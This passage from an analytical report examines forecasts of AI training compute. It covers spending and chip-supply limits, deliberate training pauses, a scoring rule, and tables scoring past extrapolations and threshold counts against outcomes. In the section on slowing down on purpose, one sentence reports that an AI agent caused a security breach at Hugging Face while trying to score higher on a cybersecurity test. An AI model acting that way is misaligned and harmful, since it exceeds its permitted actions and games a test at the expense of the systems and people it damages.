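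Growth in spending also overstates growth in computing power when prices rise. Chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, but the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in early 2026 as laboratories competed for a limited supply.

In Epoch AI's example, two companies start with a combined 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share reaches about 80% within five years. If the world total grows only 2.5x a year, as recent chip sales suggest, their share reaches that level in three years.

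A laboratory can also make a larger run by reallocating chips it already has. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and has been growing its compute about 4x a year. At that rate it would have about 3.4 million by mid-2026, and a run using 240,000 would take only 7% of them. OpenAI could make a much larger run without buying more chips if it were willing to take them from experiments and customers. But once most of its chips are on one run, it can't get another such increase by reallocating them.

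After that, frontier runs can grow only as fast as the labs' chip supply. To keep compute growing 4x a year while chips improve 1.49x a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 each year. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $7.2 trillion in 2029, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had already begun to speed up the whole economy.

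Compute would keep growing even if spending levelled off. *Slowdown After 2028*, a post on LessWrong, argues that funding cannot support the current pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. Repeating this decade's growth would then take until around 2050. The arithmetic is plausible, since a 10,000-fold increase takes 23 years at 1.49x a year.

### A slowdown based on OpenAI's budget

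Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated when growth in OpenAI's research and training compute would slow. They reconstructed that compute for 2018 to 2025, partly from the company's tax filings. For later years, they used OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that computing would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. In their projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

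They also estimated the effect on what AI can do, measured by the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on better methods, which come from experiments that also use compute. If compute growth halves, so does growth in the time horizon.

If the old trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate by 2029. With OpenAI's projected slowdown, that date moves to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

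As evidence, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both. But two families are a small sample, and they assume that AI researchers could not speed up progress without more compute. They also start from time horizons doubling every seven months. METR, which developed the measure, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November 2026, so both dates are probably too late.

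The compute forecast is more useful here than the capability forecast. OpenAI had good information about its own plans, but it could revise its budget if revenue grew faster or slower than expected. At least one leading developer did not expect to stay on the trend line through 2030, even with the money it hoped to raise.

### Slowing down on purpose

Developers can also choose to delay training. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An AI agent had caused the breach while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. More than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories later asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary (Fortune, 2026).

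On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve the security of the model's weights (its learned parameters) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if needed.

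The announcement covers only the first stage of training, and Amodei called the model the company's next one but did not give its size. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages anyway. This is possible, since the company's loss chart includes an unreleased model from November, and the chips may have stayed in use throughout.

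At 5x a year, compute grows about 20% in six weeks, so even a single complete six-week stop would lower the line by only a sixth and leave its slope unchanged. A delay before every model would matter more. If developers normally release a model trained with five times as much compute every 12 months, adding six weeks each time would cut growth from 5x to 4.2x a year. Over four years, compute would grow 320-fold instead of 625-fold.

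One company's delay also has little effect on the size of the world's largest training run if its competitors carry on. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, a rival could soon take the lead. A general slowdown would require an agreement or a law.

The limits now under discussion may not restrict compute directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. Forecasters can't convert a limit on loss into a ceiling on FLOP, because loss depends on more than compute and a laboratory within the limit could still use a lot of compute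 for reinforcement learning.

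## Scoring past extrapolations against outcomes

Forecasters have extrapolated trends in AI training compute since at least 2018, and some of their forecasts are now old enough to check. The worst was thousands of times too high within six years. Several later ones came within a factor of two of the largest training run with a published compute figure.

### A scoring rule

Forecasts made at different times need a common scale. A simple one is

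score = log₁₀(forecast / outcome) / years ahead

A positive score means the forecast was too high. If someone forecasts 10²⁷ FLOP five years ahead and the run uses 10²⁶, the error is one order of magnitude, which gives a score of 0.2 a year. Forecasting growth of 5x a year when actual growth is 4x gives a score of about 0.1. The count of years starts from the last data the forecaster could have used, even if the line on the chart starts earlier. The rule also covers whether the outcome fell inside the forecaster's range.

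The outcomes are estimates too. If developers disclose little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's training compute from its test results. When it tried this on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. Such errors make scores for recent forecasts much less reliable than scores for older ones. An outcome that is wrong by a factor of 3 changes the score by 0.48 for a one-year forecast but by only 0.08 for a six-year forecast.

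### OpenAI's 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That rate is about 11.5x a year (2^(12/3.4)). The total increase was more than 300,000-fold, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a question on a forecasting platform.

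The last big system in OpenAI's data was AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4 came out 5.4 years later. Extending the trend over that time gives

2 × 10²³ × 11.5^5.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the line was more than 5,000 times (3.7 orders of magnitude) too high, for a score of +0.69. The line reached GPT-4's training compute in September 2019.

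Alex Lyzhov pointed out in 2021, long before GPT-4, that the extrapolation was failing. GPT-3 had used barely more training compute than AlphaGo Zero, while the trend line implied an almost 600-fold increase between the two.

The starting point accounts for roughly a third of the error on a logarithmic scale, and the steep slope for the rest. AlphaGo Zero used far more training compute than other systems of its time, so even a line rising 4x a year from it would have overshot GPT-4's compute about 18-fold.

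Ryan Carey warned in 2018 that cost would end this trend within 3.5 to 10 years. He was right that it would end, but even 3.5 years was too long, because the record for training compute barely rose between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3. Cost limits how long a trend can last, but the trend can end sooner for other reasons.

### The success claimed for 4x to 5x

Epoch AI tested its recommended range of 4x to 5x growth a year by extending lines at both rates from GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP, May 2020) to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The training compute of both models fell between the lines. The lines were at about 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 was released. They were at 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 8.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP when Gemini Ultra was released, and that model's training compute was an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

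Epoch AI's range describes growth from 2020 to 2023 well, but it isn't a forecast. Epoch AI chose it in May 2024, using data that already included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Its forecast horizon is zero years, so the scoring rule gives it no score.

A fair backtest has to use only what a forecaster could have known in June 2020, when Epoch AI's database would have given 6.9x a year for the top 10 and 3.2x for all notable models. Applied to GPT-3, those rates give these results:

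| Run | Estimated compute | At 3.2x a year | At 6.9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 × 10²⁸ |

Epoch AI called the resulting projection "significantly more uncertain" but still reasonably consistent with GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It is consistent if the forecaster treats the two rates as a range, but by 2026 the top of that range is more than a hundred times the bottom.

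A forecaster interested in the largest training run would more naturally have picked the top 10 series, whose line of 6.9x a year was 55 times too high by September 2026. Even the low end of the 90% interval for that slope (5.9x to 8.0x a year) gives 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is still too high. The line for notable models was much more accurate, but most of those models were far from the frontier, so nobody in 2020 had a strong reason to prefer it for predicting the largest run.

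### Carrying the line to autumn 2026

Three models released since May 2024 are useful tests of Epoch AI's range as a forecast. The table uses the same two lines extrapolated from GPT-3.

| Run | Estimated compute | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | Between the lines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 6.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | Yes |
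| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 10²⁷ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.2 × 10²⁷ | No |

In the first two tests, the estimates fell within the range. EPRI's lower figure for Grok 3, 4 × 10²⁶, would also fall within it. But by September 2026, the 4x line was nearly twice the estimate for Astra and the 5x line was about seven times it, which gives scores of +0.11 and +0.37 over 2.3 years.

The error can also be measured in months. The 5x line reached 10²⁷ FLOP in June 2025 and the 4x line in April 2026, so a run of about that size arrived roughly 15 months late by the 5x line and five months late by the 4x line.

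The miss is not decisive, because Astra's figure is an outside estimate. If the true compute was three times as high, the run falls between the lines. The prediction also depends on the starting point. A forecaster in May 2024 might have started from Gemini Ultra, then the largest model, and predicted 2.2 × 10²⁷ to 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

The top 10 fits also did slightly better than the recommended range suggests. Epoch AI's preferred fit gave growth of 4.2x a year, with an interval of 3.6x to 4.9x, and Astra lies right at the bottom of that interval. Epoch AI set aside another fit, which gave 3.3x a year, because it included the two Go programs, which were outliers. So far that fit has been slightly closer to Astra. It was too low by a factor of 1.9, while the preferred fit was too high by a factor of 2.4.

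### The realised growth rates

The training compute record rose about 3,300-fold in the 6.3 years from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, or 3.65x a year. From GPT-4 to Astra, it rose 50-fold in just under 3.5 years, or 3.1x a year.

Growth was uneven over that period. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, the record grew about 5x a year, almost exactly matching the steeper line, so a forecaster checking that line in early 2025 would have found it accurate. From Grok 3 to Astra, the record grew only 1.7x a year.

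Transformer attributed the gap in very large models to two temporary limits. Companies needed time to build data centres, and researchers had found more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. If that is right, growth may pick up as the new data centres open. One 18-month gap between records is not enough evidence to distinguish a pause from a lasting slowdown.

In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown 5x a year since 2020. Both this figure and 3.65x can be right, because Epoch AI fits a line to the top 5 models, while 3.65x is the growth between two individual record holders. GPT-3 was unusually large for its date, so measuring from it makes later growth look slower. For planning the largest power connection, though, the record is the more relevant measure.

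Undisclosed runs could raise the realised rates. If a developer had finished a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026 without disclosing it, compute for the largest run would have grown 4.3x a year since GPT-3 and 4.2x a year since GPT-4. For growth to reach 5x a year, the run would have to use about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP measured from GPT-3, or 5 × 10²⁷ measured from GPT-4.

The estimate for Astra could also be too high. If Astra used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Grok 4 would still hold the record, and growth since GPT-4 would be only 2.5x a year.

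Vladimir Nesov, commenting in backslashN's thread, had expected a 2027 frontier model to use about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in its first stage of training. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov lowered the estimate for the company's next large model to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If a model of that size came out in mid-2027 and set the record for training compute, the record would have grown about 2.7x a year since GPT-4.

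### Projections with a date attached

Epoch AI's 2022 projection that fast growth would gradually slow towards the pace of Moore's law gave a median of 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for 2025 and a range of 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Whether it was right depends on which date in 2025 is used. On 1 January, the largest run with a published estimate was still Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10²⁵, which was within the range. Seven weeks later, xAI released Grok 3, which raised the record ninefold and put it above the projected range.

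The projection's formula measures time continuously from 2022, so its yearly figures are more naturally read as applying to the start of each year. Straight lines on a logarithmic scale between the 2025 and 2030 figures give a value for any date in between. Grok 4 was above the top of the projected range in July 2025. By September 2026 the projected median had risen to 7 × 10²⁶ and the top of the range to 1.8 × 10²⁷, and Astra was within the range. The projection was wrong for part of the time between those dates because new compute records arrive in jumps.

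Ajeya Cotra took a different route in a 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy. As Epoch AI describes it, Cotra forecast the price of compute, the amount developers would spend and the progress in algorithms separately, instead of extending a trend in training compute. Cotra's main assumptions were that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, that this would double every 2.5 years, and that a developer would spend $1 billion on one run by 2025. The physical compute is then

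10¹⁷ × 2^(5/2.5) × 10⁹ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so by mid-2025 Cotra's forecast was 20% too low. Scored at the start of that year, before Grok 3, the same forecast would have been eight times too high. Cotra assumed spending would double every two years after 2025, which puts the largest run of September 2026 at about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, almost exactly Astra's estimate.

Some of this was luck, because two errors roughly cancelled. GPT-4's training run cost $40 million and got about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2023, already more than Cotra expected for 2025. But spending was running below the forecast, since the trend in training costs reached $1 billion only around 2027. Cotra's assumptions imply growth of only 1.9x a year after 2025, so the forecast will soon be too low unless the recent slowdown lasts.

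The table scores these forecasts and the earlier lines against the same outcome, about 10²⁷ FLOP in September 2026.

| Forecast | Latest data | Forecast FLOP | Error in orders of magnitude | Score | Inside stated range? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trend, from AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 5 × 10³² | +5.7 | +0.65 | None given |
| Top 10 fit, 6.9x | June 2020 | 5.5 × 10²⁸ | +1.7 | +0.28 | No |
| Notable models fit, 3.2x | June 2020 | 4 × 10²⁶ | −0.4 | −0.06 | Yes |
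| Cotra, price and spending | 2020 | 1.1 × 10²⁷ | under 0.1 | +0.01 | Not scored |
| Epoch AI, fading growth | Early 2022 | 7 × 10²⁶ | −0.2 | −0.04 | Yes |
| Epoch AI, 4x | May 2024 | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | +0.3 | +0.11 | No |
| Epoch AI, 5x | May 2024 | 7.2 × 10²⁷ | +0.9 | +0.37 | No |

The two forecasts that expected growth to slow, Cotra's and Epoch AI's from 2022, score best. But every score depends on how much compute Astra used, which is uncertain. If it used 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the 4x line becomes the most accurate forecast in the table, and the 2022 projection is more than four times too low. Only the forecasts in the top two rows fail under either figure, and both used slopes from the years when the largest training runs were growing fastest.

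*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, included a compute forecast by Romeo Dean. In the scenario, the leading company has a public model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2025. The largest known training run at that point, Grok 4, used half as much. Astra came close to 10²⁷ FLOP about nine months later.

Dean's assumptions about chips were more accurate. According to Kumar and Manning, Dean expected the world's stock of AI-relevant computing power to grow 2.25x a year as chips became more numerous and more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. The gap is 0.05 orders of magnitude a year, smaller than the error of most straight-line extrapolations of compute for the largest training run. Sales are spread over many customers and millions of chips, while the size of the largest run depends on how one company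 decides to use its cluster.

### Counting models above a threshold

Regulators who use compute thresholds need to know how many models will cross them, as well as how large the biggest will be. Two forecasts from spring 2025 addressed this.

Kumar and Manning expected the total compute available for AI to grow about 4.1x a year. They took a weighted average of Dean's 3.4x for compute in use and the 6.3x growth in total training compute in Epoch AI's database, giving Dean's figure three times as much weight. They assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. The largest run each year got between 5% and 50% of the training compute. In 2023, for example, Gemini Ultra took 37% of that year's training compute. They then divided the rest among size bands in the historical proportions and drew models at random from each band until its share ran out.

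Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and training time. It also estimated how many notable models would come out each year, then worked down from the largest run, drawing the models' sizes from the historical distribution. In the median scenario, training compute grew 4.6x a year. Epoch AI checked the total power that all the projected runs would need in 2030, found it unreasonably high in two scenarios, and lowered the investment figures.

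| Models above the threshold | Epoch AI | Kumar and Manning |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, end of 2025 | about 10 | 7 (3 to 11) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, end of 2026 | about 30 (10 to 80) | 24 (12 to 38) |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, end of 2026 | – | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, end of 2028 | – | 81 (45 to 148) |

Epoch AI's range for 2026 runs from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one, while Kumar and Manning give 90% intervals. The central figures are close, but this adds little confidence because both forecasts used the same database.

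The clearest result so far is for 10²⁷ FLOP. Kumar and Manning's interval for the number of models above that level at the end of 2025 was zero to zero, which held, since Grok 4 used half that amount. Their range for the end of 2026 would hold if Astra passes that level or if no model does. Their forecast for the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP also fits the count so far. They expected 32 to 64 models above it by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had counted 33 by about the middle of the year, with another 22 that might qualify.

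The 10²⁶ counts are harder to settle. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed only two models with estimates that high, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and marked Opus 4 "speculative". Kumar and Manning had reported two such models in April, before Opus 4 came out, so one of those must have dropped off the list, perhaps because Epoch AI revised an estimate. Grok 4 and Astra have since joined the list of large runs, but reaching 30 would take many more.

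Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP makes that total less likely. The effect on the count may be smaller than it sounds, because Epoch AI counts distinct training runs, and several Claude versions built on one run would count at most once.

Estimates of training compute based on test results come out too high when better training methods raise a model's results without extra compute. Epoch AI declined to use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. A count based on such estimates would include models that never crossed the compute threshold, and would make a high forecast look more accurate than it was.

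Kumar and Manning tested their model by running it for 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with actual counts for three fixed thresholds and three distances from the frontier. All 24 observed counts fell inside the 90% intervals, which they call "considerable evidence" that the forecasts will hold. This evidence is weaker than they suggest, because they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years, and because both the forecast and the outcome were zero in four of the 24 cases. Some intervals were also very wide, such as 36 to 128 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023, when the actual count was 54.

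Their estimate for 2024 is a better sign, because they left that year out of the fit, as new models take months to reach the database. They estimated 23 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. This was only a partial forecast, since they had set the size of the year's largest model to match the data.

### Prediction platforms and expert surveys

In September 2025, when the 5x line from GPT-3 had already passed 10²⁷ FLOP, the RAND Forecasting Initiative opened a question on whether anyone would train a model with at least that much compute before June 2027. The question relies on developers' statements or, failing those, on Epoch AI's estimates, regardless of how confident Epoch AI is in them. Astra's estimate is just under the threshold, so a revision of a few percent could decide the answer, even though the estimate may be off by a factor of three. The question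 closes in June 2027, so the platform's forecasters don't have a final score yet.

Expert surveys have mostly covered AI capabilities and revenue. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared such forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. AI experts did better but were still too cautious.

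*AI 2027* made the same kind of error on revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Under the scoring rule, this underestimate is −0.16 orders of magnitude a year, whereas *AI 2027* overestimated the size of the largest training run.

Survey forecasts were least accurate on mathematics. According to Todd, more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

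Since 2024, the 4x to 5x lines have overestimated the compute used in the largest known training run, while most people underestimated what AI models would be able to do. Todd's early forecasts were too low partly because they averaged a faster recent trend with a slower long-term one, and the faster trend continued. For training compute, by contrast, steeper slopes have been less accurate. Because the forecasts had different targets, these results can't show whether experts would have predicted training compute better than a straight line.
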